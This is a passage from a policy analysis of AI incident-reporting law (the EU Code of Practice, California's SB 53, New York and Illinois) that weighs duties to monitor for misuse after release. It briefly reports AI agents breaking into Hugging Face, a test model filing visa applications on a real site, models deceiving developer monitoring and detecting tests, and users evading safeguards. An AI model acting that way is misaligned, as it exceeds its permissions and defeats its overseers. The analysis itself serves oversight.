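| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Small: it would mainly help if an employee misused a model |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Large in the gravest cases: an investigator could examine what staff knew and why they didn't act |
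| Require more reliable ways to attribute agents | Moderate: victims could find out whose model attacked them, unless the attacker had hidden it |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Large: a developer can't reconstruct a user's conversations after deleting them |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Moderate: companies would have less to fear from admitting that a user got past their safeguards |
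| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry | Large: a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's |

Data preservation has the most obvious drawback, a risk to privacy. Logs from an internal test contain little about the public, but logs of misuse are stored with millions of customers' private conversations. A rule could require developers to keep only flagged conversations and the related account records, but it would not preserve records of any misuse that the classifier missed.

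A safe harbour would also need limits. It might protect a company from a regulator's penalty but not from victims' lawsuits, which may worry the company more after a shooting like the one at Tumbler Ridge. If it also blocked those lawsuits, a company could escape responsibility for serious negligence by reporting early. A narrower version could stop the regulator from penalising a company on the basis of its report alone but still let victims sue.

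### Which near misses to report

Making near misses reportable would have a limited effect in the United States, because what counts as a near miss depends on which harms are reportable. Under California's definition of catastrophic risk, catching a user with working instructions for a nerve agent could count, because an attack might have killed more than 50 people. The Tumbler Ridge account would not, because the law doesn't cover ordinary shootings. In the EU, where one death is enough to make an incident reportable, that account might have counted as a near miss.

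The duty would also need a minimum threshold. Chatbots presumably refuse many requests for help with weapons, and a separate report on each would overwhelm a small office. Individual reports would be more useful when a user gets past the safeguards and obtains substantial help. The developer could report the total number of refused requests every few months.

Arnold and Llerena would select incidents for reporting by what the government or the public is likely to learn from them. Reportable events would include unexpected ones, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security. This test suits misuse well because a safeguard can fail without anyone getting hurt. The test is also vague, so they want regulators to be able to refine the list as they learn which events matter. They argue that the law can cover more kinds of events if each report is short,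 and they would let companies anonymise and combine some reports.

California would have to create much of that power. According to the California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 was amended to address opponents' concerns, and the amendments removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General make regulations.

### How legislators and developers responded

Some California politicians blame Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Newsom's spokesperson replied that the governor had since signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The panel proposals Newsom published in November would be such an update.

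Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they didn't regret opposing it. Khanna wants a federal AI safety institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the intrusion. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, was more worried about the existing law and said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

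OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but after the intrusion it called for a stronger SB 53. According to a blog post by Goryachev, it argued that AI safety rules have to come from state law because no federal AI safety statute exists. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reports that the company also plans to define standards for when and how to disclose such incidents. Unless OpenAI puts those standards in its SB 53 framework, California probably couldn't enforce them.

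In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents. The day after his appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to them.

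A developer that ignored the task force might face political pressure but no obvious legal penalty, because there is no clear federal duty to report. Michael's process is meant to cover breaches, hacks and other incidents, but it is unclear from that description whether a developer would have to report a customer who used its model to hack somebody else.

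## Obliged to look, or only to report what is known

Only the EU Code of Practice expressly requires developers to keep looking for risks such as misuse after release, and it lets them choose how. The three US state laws require a developer to report an incident once it knows of one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of those laws by the think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI), describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same focus on published frameworks in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. Under this approach, a developer has to monitor its users only if it promises to.

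Illinois is the hardest state to place. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says developers have 72 hours from "identifying" an incident to report it, but that wording may be a loose paraphrase of a trigger like New York's. The article also gives the property damage threshold as $1 million, probably a slip for $1 billion, since it says the law mirrors California's and New York's. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists incident reporting among the duties that start in January 2028, and lists no duty to monitor.

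| Instrument | Express duty to monitor | What starts the deadline | Knowledge required | Harm threshold for misuse | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, by "appropriate" methods | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | Awareness, though reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough | One death, or another serious harm such as a serious cybersecurity breach | No separate report, but may require a Model Report update |
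| California's SB 53 | No | "Discovering" the incident | Probably actual knowledge | Usually more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Not reportable |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief in one | Known facts, and what they reasonably suggest | Same as California | Not reportable |
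| Illinois's act | Apparently not | "Identifying" the incident | Probably actual knowledge | Probably the same as California | Probably not reportable |
| Developers' frameworks | Only what each company promises | No deadline beyond the law's | Set by the law | Set by the law | No promise to report them |

### Why looking less can pay

Suppose two developers each have ten reportable events in a year and must report only those they detect. Company A scans nearly all its traffic and detects eight. Company B relies on a complaints address and detects two. If both file their reports on time, neither is in breach, although the state never learns of ten of the twenty events.

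Company A has also paid for the scanning, and its eight reports will probably bring more questions from officials. Anyone comparing the two totals would conclude that company B has the safer model. If company A cut its monitoring to company B's level, it would save money and appear to have improved.

Some evidence suggests that developers miss incidents until they have a reason to look. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other developers quickly found similar incidents that had not been "previously discovered or disclosed", according to Matias and Zhang. GovAI says the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators. It concludes that the reporting rules have gaps in how they help people discover incidents. Most of these incidents involved agents acting on their own, but a user who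 hides what he is doing should be at least as easy to miss.

The incentive matters less at the current American thresholds. If somebody kills 60 people with a nerve agent, the attack will be widely reported, and police may well learn from the attacker's laptop whether a model helped.

A duty to look matters much more for near misses than for misuse that causes harm, because near misses often leave no victim and no police file. The developer may be the only one who could find them. A law that made near misses reportable without requiring developers to look for them would therefore give developers a stronger reason than they have now to look less.

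California may be about to make this mistake. The main recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, include wider incident reporting and independent verification during deployment, but no duty to detect incidents. The Institute for Law & AI, which also published Bastians and Herbosch's article on the EU rules, recommends that California make more events reportable, including near misses, and also require "reasonable incident detection procedures" so that developers don't benefit from willful blindness.

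### What a monitoring duty changes

Under a monitoring duty, company B could be in breach even though it filed both its reports on time. The regulator would only have to show that a complaints address was an inadequate way to look for misuse. It wouldn't have to find the eight events that company B missed.

A regulator could use planted requests to test whether a company's low total of reports comes from a safe model or from poor monitoring. Suppose an inspector sends companies A and B 100 fake requests each for help with weapons, written the way a real attacker would write them. Company A's system flags 80. Company B's flags none, because it relies on complaints and nobody complains about a fake request.

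However, a monitoring duty doesn't remove the reward for looking less unless it sets some minimum. Under Measure 3.5 of the EU Code, monitoring need only be "appropriate", so company B would have no reason to change its methods until the AI Office rejected them.

### Would developers look anyway?

Developers have commercial reasons to look for misuse. Criminals often pay with stolen cards, business customers ask about security, and a developer whose model helps with an attack can expect bad publicity. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign and OpenAI detected the Tumbler Ridge account, although no AI law required either company to look. Reporting also brings a developer less publicity than one might expect, because California exempts incident reports from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025).

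These reasons are strongest for misuse that would embarrass the company or cost it money. If a paying customer uses a model to plan a burglary and nobody ever traces the plan to the model, the developer loses nothing by missing it. California's legislature didn't think voluntary disclosure was enough. In findings that Cal OES reproduces, it said that not all developers were reporting in a way that was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.

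A developer might also monitor because it fears a lawsuit. People in California are generally liable for injuries caused by their "lack of ordinary care", according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, and a court could decide that a careful developer would have watched for an obvious danger. The analysis concerns a bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill would help plaintiffs little in misuse cases, because the developer's main defence will be that a criminal caused the harm.

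The history of SB 53 suggests that the bill does not itself create a duty of care, although Brookings argues that it turns catastrophic risk into "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Senator Wiener ended one message with the words "No liability" when he announced amendments in July 2025. The amended version made developers publish their safety protocols instead of making them liable for critical harms. A plaintiff could still use a published framework as evidence of what a careful developer does, but would need to base the claim on other law.

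Lawsuits can also discourage monitoring. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for not warning the police about an account that the company had detected and banned. If OpenAI had never examined the account, the province would first have had to argue that the company should have examined it, which is harder. A company's lawyers could wrongly conclude that monitoring less is safer.

### "Should have known"

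The law sometimes treats people as knowing what they would have found out by taking reasonable care, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. If it applied to incident reports, company B couldn't rely on its ignorance, because a reasonable developer would have found more than two of the ten events.

None of the reporting triggers clearly goes that far. New York's comes closest, because the 72-hour reporting period can start before anyone at the company has concluded that an incident occurred. But the developer must first have learned the facts behind that conclusion, and it probably hasn't if they are only in its own logs, which nobody has opened.

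California's word, "discovering", is weaker still. A court could read it broadly, since the Act calls for a liberal interpretation and courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. That reading would probably cover a manager who ordered staff not to open a file, but probably not a company that scanned little because scanning is expensive or because it had promised its customers privacy.

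The EU Code's reporting deadlines also start when the developer becomes aware of an incident, but its monitoring duty partly makes up for this. A developer that should have known about an incident but didn't might meet every deadline in Commitment 9 and still breach Commitment 3, which includes the monitoring duty in Measure 3.5.

Even ambitious proposals tend to require developers to report only what they know. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would have developers give reasons before release why a model doesn't threaten national security, then report any event that weakens one of those reasons, including near misses and early warnings. But the 24-hour deadline would start only once the developer had discovered the event, so a developer that monitored less would still have less to report.

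### Reports from outside

A developer that doesn't look for misuse may still learn of it from a victim, a journalist or a police officer, and that knowledge can start the reporting deadline. The texts support this reply better than the others. Measure 9.1 of the EU Code requires developers to review outside sources such as police and media reports. In New York, an outsider's evidence can supply the facts for a reasonable belief. SB 53 requires developers to publish a way to contact them, but not to investigate what people send.

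Tips work best when victims know which product harmed them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported product problems. It found that 81% told a retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. Someone who loses their savings to a scam written by a chatbot isn't the developer's customer and has no obvious place to report it. They might report it to Cal OES, but SB 53 doesn't require the office to pass the report on to the developer.

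Employees and contractors who review flagged conversations may learn of misuse that managers would prefer not to hear about. California's expert panel wants to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to a CalMatters story republished by the Long Beach Post. Even with that protection, reviewers could report only what a classifier or a tip had brought to their attention.

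### What nine other industries do

Wei and Heim studied US incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Mandatory reporting in these industries generally covers severe harm, while near misses usually go through voluntary channels. For example, airlines must report certain accidents, but pilots can choose whether to report a near miss.

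Both channels provide useful information. By one estimate, manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database. But severe harm is rare, so mandatory reports leave out most of what goes wrong. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, and 82% caused none.

The wording of a mandatory reporting threshold can strongly affect what companies report. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies didn't report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. SB 53's exception for publicly accessible information could similarly tempt AI developers to underreport.

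The best-known voluntary channel is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. It is run by NASA rather than the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The railways copied the design, also under NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

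Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as cooperative as airlines. The developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share data about their models, and the industry has almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. California partly separates collecting reports from enforcement, since Cal OES receives the reports and the Attorney General seeks penalties. But SB 53 doesn't bar the state from using developers' reports against them.

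A pilot who nearly hits another aircraft knows it, but a developer won't know that a user nearly succeeded in making a weapon unless a person or an automated system was monitoring the model's use. A voluntary channel could persuade developers to share more of what they have found, but it can't collect near misses that they never detected. For misuse, then, combining mandatory and voluntary reporting would not uncover the eight events that company B missed.

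### The case against a general duty to monitor

A general duty to look for misuse would mean examining private conversations, even if only software did it. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, their debts and their marriages. Some would stop asking if they knew that the law required software to check every message for signs of crime. The records would also attract hackers, and governments that wanted to search them for information unrelated to weapons.

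False alarms make this worse. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and its classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, or 100,000 a day. If a reviewer can read 200 a day, the developer would need 500 reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time reading harmless private conversations. A second classifier could remove most of the false alarms, but it would also filter out some real misuse.

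Monitoring also takes computing power, and OpenAI's new system reportedly adds an overhead of about 20%. The industry has complained about much lighter duties. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association objected that SB 53's "vague disclosure and reporting mandates create a new layer of operational burdens", according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). A vague monitoring duty would cost more than those mandates, and small frontier developers would have less revenue to pay for it.

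There is also a reasonable argument for waiting. AEI considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as letting developers design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise. A law that specified today's classifiers could leave developers maintaining them long after attackers had learned to get past them.

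This is a good argument against prescribing methods, but it depends on the public learning how well developers monitor, and little of that becomes public under SB 53. California could require each developer to publish what share of its traffic it scans and how many planted requests its system catches, in which case Company B would have to report zero.

The privacy and cost objections are strongest against a duty to search every conversation for any kind of wrongdoing, and much weaker against a duty limited to weapons and major cyberattacks, where software does the first check and people read only what it flags. The "reasonable" procedures that the Institute for Law & AI proposes could take that form. The state would still need somebody able to judge whether a developer's procedures were reasonable. Otherwise, company B would declare that its complaints address was a reasonable procedure.

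## Why most duties fall before release

The state laws are least exact about what happens after release, when the detection procedures that the Institute for Law & AI proposes would apply. They are much more exact about what a developer must publish when it releases a model. The EU Code requires more after release than the state laws do, but it is also most detailed about the documents due at release.

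| Duty | When it is due | What it specifies | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | Usually by release, then after certain findings or at least every six months for the most capable models | Detailed contents, including samples from each relevant test | The AI Office |
| California's transparency report | At or before release of a new or substantially modified model | Seven items, plus four summaries from large developers | The public |
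| California's internal-use summaries | Every three months, unless the developer sets another schedule | A summary of any assessment it has made | Cal OES |
| EU post-market monitoring | From release to retirement | "Appropriate" monitoring by methods the developer chooses | The AI Office, mainly through the Model Report |
| EU incident reports | 2 to 15 days after awareness | Nine items | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
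| California's incident reports | 15 days after discovery | Four items | Cal OES, with anonymised totals for the public |

### What developers write at release

The Model Report is based on a full risk assessment, in which the developer identifies the systemic risks, works out how each could arise, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The report then describes the model, the test results and the safeguards, and justifies the decision to release. For each relevant test, the Code requires at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that an official can judge whether the test was realistic.

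California's transparency report covers much less. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. According to the Assembly privacy committee's September 2025 analysis, large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They can put this in a system card, which most of them already publish.

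The frameworks also focus more on the period before release. Of the ten subjects a large developer must cover, only "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" is mainly about what happens after release.

The EU Code departs from this pattern because it can require a developer to update the Model Report based on what the developer learns after release. But even the Code sets a minimum number of samples only for tests, not for real conversations.

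### What a test can show and what monitoring can show

A test can reveal an ability before anyone has tried to misuse it. Staff can switch off the safeguards, set a task that would be a crime outside a laboratory, and compare the result with an expert's work. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) states that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Monitoring might never have shown this, because few customers ask questions that hard and most who do have good reasons.

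Testing a model before release can't show what strangers will do with it. Chayes and colleagues compare this to judging whether a knife is safe in general, which is different from judging whether it is safe on a playground. They also warn that models can often detect testing, so a test may underestimate the harm a model would cause in real use.

Tests of refusals have a statistical limit too. Suppose staff send a model 10,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. A model that fails 3 times in 10,000 would still pass this test about one time in 20, so the developer can't confidently rule out that failure rate. If users send 1,000 such requests a day, the model could answer about 110 a year. The true number could be higher, because users keep inventing new prompts after the test.

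Monitoring can find those prompts and show how many people use them. It can also connect harmless-looking requests from one account, like the ones the hackers in Anthropic's espionage case split their work into. But it can do this only after people have access to the model, and some of them may get what they want before the misuse is detected.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law focused even more on the period before release. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down.

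Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to keep records that would let outsiders repeat its tests, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

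SB 1047 would also have done more about misuse after release than SB 53 does. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a "critical failure" of their controls could count as one if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Developers might therefore have had to report a jailbreak that gave users working instructions for a nerve agent, even if no one had yet used the instructions. The bill didn't expressly require developers to monitor their users, though a court might have read that requirement into its general duty to take reasonable care.

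Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

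None of this is an objection to regulating before release, and Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. If anything, his complaint about settings suggested looking at how people use models, which a state can observe only after release. SB 53 didn't follow that suggestion, and it kept the 10^26 threshold.

### What the expert report recommended

After the veto, Newsom asked Chayes and two other academics to lead a group on how California should govern frontier AI. Their June 2025 report didn't endorse any bill. They argued that no safety policy can prevent every serious harm, so the state needs to learn what goes wrong once people are using a model. They recommended "adverse event reporting", in which developers must report certain harms and users may choose to.

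Reporting was appealing partly because of its low cost. A developer spends money only when something happens, and the government mostly waits for reports instead of monitoring companies continuously. The group advised starting with a narrow list of harms and widening it as evidence came in, because some broad systems in other fields had produced more reports than officials could handle. SB 53 starts with a narrow list but leaves any widening to the legislature.

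Chayes and colleagues also recognised that the reporting system could miss a lot. They noted poor compliance with other mandatory reporting rules, such as those for vaccine reactions, and wrote that companies "must be equipped to monitor for the reportable event", a condition that SB 53 left out.

They also suggested exempting a developer from mandatory reporting if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary. SB 53 contains no such exemption, which would have shifted the law further towards duties before release. The exemption could encourage better testing, but it would be a poor way to handle misuse, because developers would no longer have to report what their tests had missed.

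### How the duties after release shrank

An earlier draft of SB 53 had stronger wording on misuse. According to the committee's July 2025 analysis, it would have required developers to publish the procedures they would use to "monitor critical safety incidents" involving models they controlled, and to state whom they would notify and how quickly.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 in early July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
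|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty before release | Test the model, and don't release it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report | Publish a safety framework and a transparency report |
| Cyberattack directed by a user | Covered if the model gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure | Covered if the model assisted | Not covered |
| Reportable before any harm | Several kinds of event, including failed controls, if they demonstrably raised the risk | Unauthorised access to weights; a model's deception of its developer | A model's deception, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
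| Finding incidents | No express duty | Publish procedures to "monitor" incidents | Publish an approach to "identifying and responding to" them |

In every version, an attack also had to be very large to count as the most serious kind of harm. The July text was broader here too, because it counted damage from a "scheme, or course of conduct", not just from a single incident. A gang's thefts from 1,000 companies could have counted together towards the $1 billion threshold.

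The change from "monitor" to "identifying" may matter less than it seems, because both versions required developers only to publish their procedures, not to have good ones. But a company that has to describe how it monitors will find it awkward to admit that it doesn't monitor.

### Explanations for the imbalance

Cost is a well-documented reason for relying on published documents. Chayes and colleagues argued that companies already produce much of the information for their own use, so they can share it cheaply. SB 53's sponsors similarly called its requirements minimal, in the Senate's floor analysis, compared with what large developers were already doing voluntarily. Developers already tested their models before release and published the results, so a law modelled on their habits would naturally focus on the time around release.

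Documents are also cheap for a state to check. California's justice department expected to need eight staff, at about $2 million a year, to review incident reports, investigate and enforce the bill. Eight people can easily check that a transparency report contains the required items, but they would struggle to judge whether several companies were scanning their traffic well enough. A reasonable inference is that legislators left out a monitoring duty for this reason.

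Industry pressure is also documented. The September analysis lists 13 ways the committee's earlier version had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". They include limiting some incident categories to actual harm and simplifying what developers must disclose.

Lobbying explains why SB 53 is weak better than it explains why most of its duties fall before release. Some of the developers' lobbyists opposed disclosure as well as rules on conduct. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, told the Senate that publishing detailed reports at release would hurt competition and could reveal weaknesses to attackers. Cuts to the bill also removed independent audits and kept internal risk assessments from the public. But the narrower definition of an incident reduced coverage of misuse the most, because incident reports were almost the only thing SB 53 required about users' behaviour.

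A fear of irreversible harm clearly motivated SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) quotes a warning from AI company employees about human extinction and calls risk assessments before release "the bare minimum". That fear was a good reason for a bill that could stop a release, but it explains SB 53 less well, because SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report on the same day as the model. Publishing a report alongside a dangerous model doesn't prevent harm, although having to write it may make the developer more careful.

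Published weights are an obstacle to monitoring, but they don't explain why the state laws have no monitoring duty for ChatGPT or Claude. Legislators knew about the obstacle, and a law can easily make an exception for published weights. The July text called for monitoring procedures only where the developer controlled the model, and SB 1047 had limited incident reports on modified copies in the same way.

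Evidence that privacy shaped the American laws is harder to find. Chayes and colleagues mention that disclosing "detailed usage data" could raise privacy problems, but they thought privacy was overwhelmingly not an issue for the disclosures they discussed. The committee's list of cuts doesn't mention privacy. Privacy is a serious argument against monitoring, but that doesn't show it was why legislators left monitoring out. The evidence is better for the EU Code, which specifies that logging should preserve privacy.

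Finally, a release happens on a known date, and anyone can check whether a document appeared by then. This explanation is also an inference. The closest support comes from the expert group, which points out in its discussion of thresholds that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts but can't measure a model's effects until people use it. If companies have to know in advance whether a law covers them, the law will tend to rely on facts available early.

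But a date doesn't have to be a release date, as California's regular internal-use summaries show.

### Whether the balance should move

The public knows least about what happens after release. Chayes and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored major developers on disclosure. Developers averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for safeguards, but only 15% for their models' effects after release. SB 53 mostly adds disclosure about risks and safeguards. That leaves out cases like the Tumbler Ridge account, because no test before release could have identified the user.

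Safeguards also become less effective as users find ways around them. Pesticide regulators deal with a similar problem by re-evaluating products already in use as the science changes.

Researchers had proposed a more even balance before either California bill passed. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggested that developers give governments risk assessments from both before and after release, along with usage statistics, near misses and descriptions of their monitoring. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, and two of his co-authors worked there, so the proposal came partly from within the industry. Developers would also have received safety information from one another, but only if they contributed their own.

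The best argument for placing most duties before release is that monitoring comes too late to prevent the worst harms. Suppose a model can design a virus that spreads easily, and a user obtains the design three days after release. If the developer detects this on the fourth day, it can ban the account but can't take back the design. It also can't recall model weights it has published. For these dangers, a test that stops or delays a release prevents more harm than any amount of monitoring afterwards.

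This reply is right about weapons and published weights, and it is a good reason not to cut testing to make room for monitoring. It is much weaker for hosted models and for misuse that builds up over weeks, such as a hacking campaign, where detection on the fourth day can prevent most of the damage. It is also a weak defence of SB 53, which requires a developer to delay a release over test results only if the developer's own framework does.

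California could add a duty after release and still keep the advantages of a document due at a set time. Each large developer might publish a second transparency report six months after a release. The report would have to state how many cases of serious misuse the developer had confirmed, how it had looked for them, which safeguards users had got past and what it had changed. The figures would be totals, so the company would not have to share any customer's conversations. With so few large developers, the state would receive perhaps a few dozen reports a year.

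## Which deployments the duties reach

A transparency report published six months after release could count only misuse the developer had detected. How much a developer can detect depends largely on who runs the model and who stores the conversations.

### Open weights

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. If a chemistry student downloads them, spends a weekend training the model to stop refusing requests, and asks his copy about nerve agents, the developer receives no information about what he did.

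In the EU, the developer of an open-source model with systemic risk still has all its duties. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation rules, but the European Commission says the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Code of Practice doesn't relax its monitoring rules for these models, though fewer of its monitoring methods work on them. The developer can search forums, code repositories and malware collections, accept tips and support outside research. A watermark might help trace text to a downloaded copy, unless the person who retrained the model removed it.

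The Code's firmest monitoring obligation covers only products that the developer itself offers, so it doesn't apply to a company that publishes weights and runs no chatbot. Such a company could also argue that its monitoring duty ends when it deletes the download page, because Samwald and colleagues define post-market monitoring as lasting until the model's retirement "from being made available on the market". The definition doesn't specify who has to be making the model available, so the AI Office could reply that other websites still offer it.

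Withdrawing a model can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded, so the Code's most useful suggestion for open weights is to hold them back at first and widen access on the basis of monitoring. The Code gives this as an example of a safeguard. A developer could host a model for six months, learn how users get past its refusals, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

California has no exception for open weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deploying a model to include making it available for "modification" or "copying", so publishing weights triggers the transparency report. But the incident categories fit open-weight models badly. For example, one category involves a model deceiving its developer's monitoring, which can hardly happen if the developer doesn't monitor the model.

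Tampering with weights counts only if it is "unauthorized", which may depend on the licence. If the licence forbids removing the refusals, the student's retraining is arguably unauthorised, and a single poisoning that resulted from it could be reportable. If the licence allows any change, the same poisoning probably isn't reportable. On this reading, a developer could reduce its reporting duty by writing a more permissive licence, though legislators presumably had theft and sabotage in mind. The New York State Senate used the same wording.

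### Cloud platforms and other companies' products

When a bank builds an assistant on a frontier model that it accesses through a cloud platform, the bank holds its customers' conversations and the platform may hold logs of the requests, but the model's developer may hold neither.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who is responsible when one company builds a product on another's model. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a developer that supplies a model to a company in the EU remains responsible for the model, while the company that builds it into a product is responsible for the resulting AI system. Selling access through a cloud service counts as placing the model on the market.

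The developer therefore has to report serious incidents using records that other companies hold. Under the Code, working with those companies "may involve" agreements to share information, but the developer doesn't have to make such agreements. The developer must also tell those companies about reporting channels, though a line in the documentation could be enough.

New York and California put the reporting duty on the developer alone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host, license or build on other companies' models aren't frontier developers in New York. California defines the term the same way. If an engineer at the cloud platform notices an agent attacking a power company, neither state's law requires the platform to tell the state or the developer. The supply-chain reporting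 that Matias and Zhang propose would close this gap.

A contract can also close this gap if the developer wants the information. In June 2026 Anthropic applied special data terms to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* required that prompts and answers be kept for at least 30 days and that automated systems check them, including when customers used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A post on Hacker News quotes Amazon's cloud business as telling customers that the retained data would leave its "data and security boundary". A developer with a model that customers want can evidently get logs from a reseller, but none of the laws requires it to ask for them.

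### Customers whose prompts the developer doesn't keep

Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the developer deletes their prompts and answers once it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that its staff can't review these customers' content and that its existing safety systems assess each interaction separately. Such systems could easily miss an attack split into harmless-looking tasks, like the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered.

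Anthropic's June terms ruled out zero data retention for the two models. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the terms overrode existing customer agreements. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.

Anthropic's data retention requirement lasted less than three months. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms couldn't adopt the models under the requirement, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. Anthropic had argued that some misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers and was hard to detect without monitoring traffic. It dropped the requirement after talks with more than 100 customers.

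Both companies now want to monitor without holding the data:

- **Anthropic** announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores activity data in the customer's own cloud account and lets the customer decide who reviews flagged activity. It planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention.
- **OpenAI** previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. It looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the content, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers who use it must provide storage that they control. In its data terms, OpenAI reserves the right to make models ineligible for zero retention.

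None of the laws prohibits zero retention. The EU Code requires "appropriate" monitoring, and checking requests one at a time will become harder to defend for a dangerous model once developers can look for patterns across requests without keeping prompts. After a serious incident, though, a developer that kept no prompts can record that it doesn't have them.

A safety signal may also not be enough to start a reporting deadline. Suppose OpenAI learns only that an account shows a pattern typical of hacking. It hasn't discovered a catastrophe, and it probably doesn't have the facts for a "reasonable belief" in one under New York's law. If the customer's staff later find that a thief used the customer's credentials to attack a hospital, OpenAI may never hear about it. The contract could require the customer to report such findings to OpenAI, and the AI Office would be sensible to ask whether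 the contract does so.

There is still a good case for zero retention. A hospital has strong reasons to keep patients' records away from an AI company, and it can supervise its own employees. Developers most need the new systems to work when somebody has stolen the hospital's credentials, because the hospital can't supervise that person.

### When somebody else has changed the model

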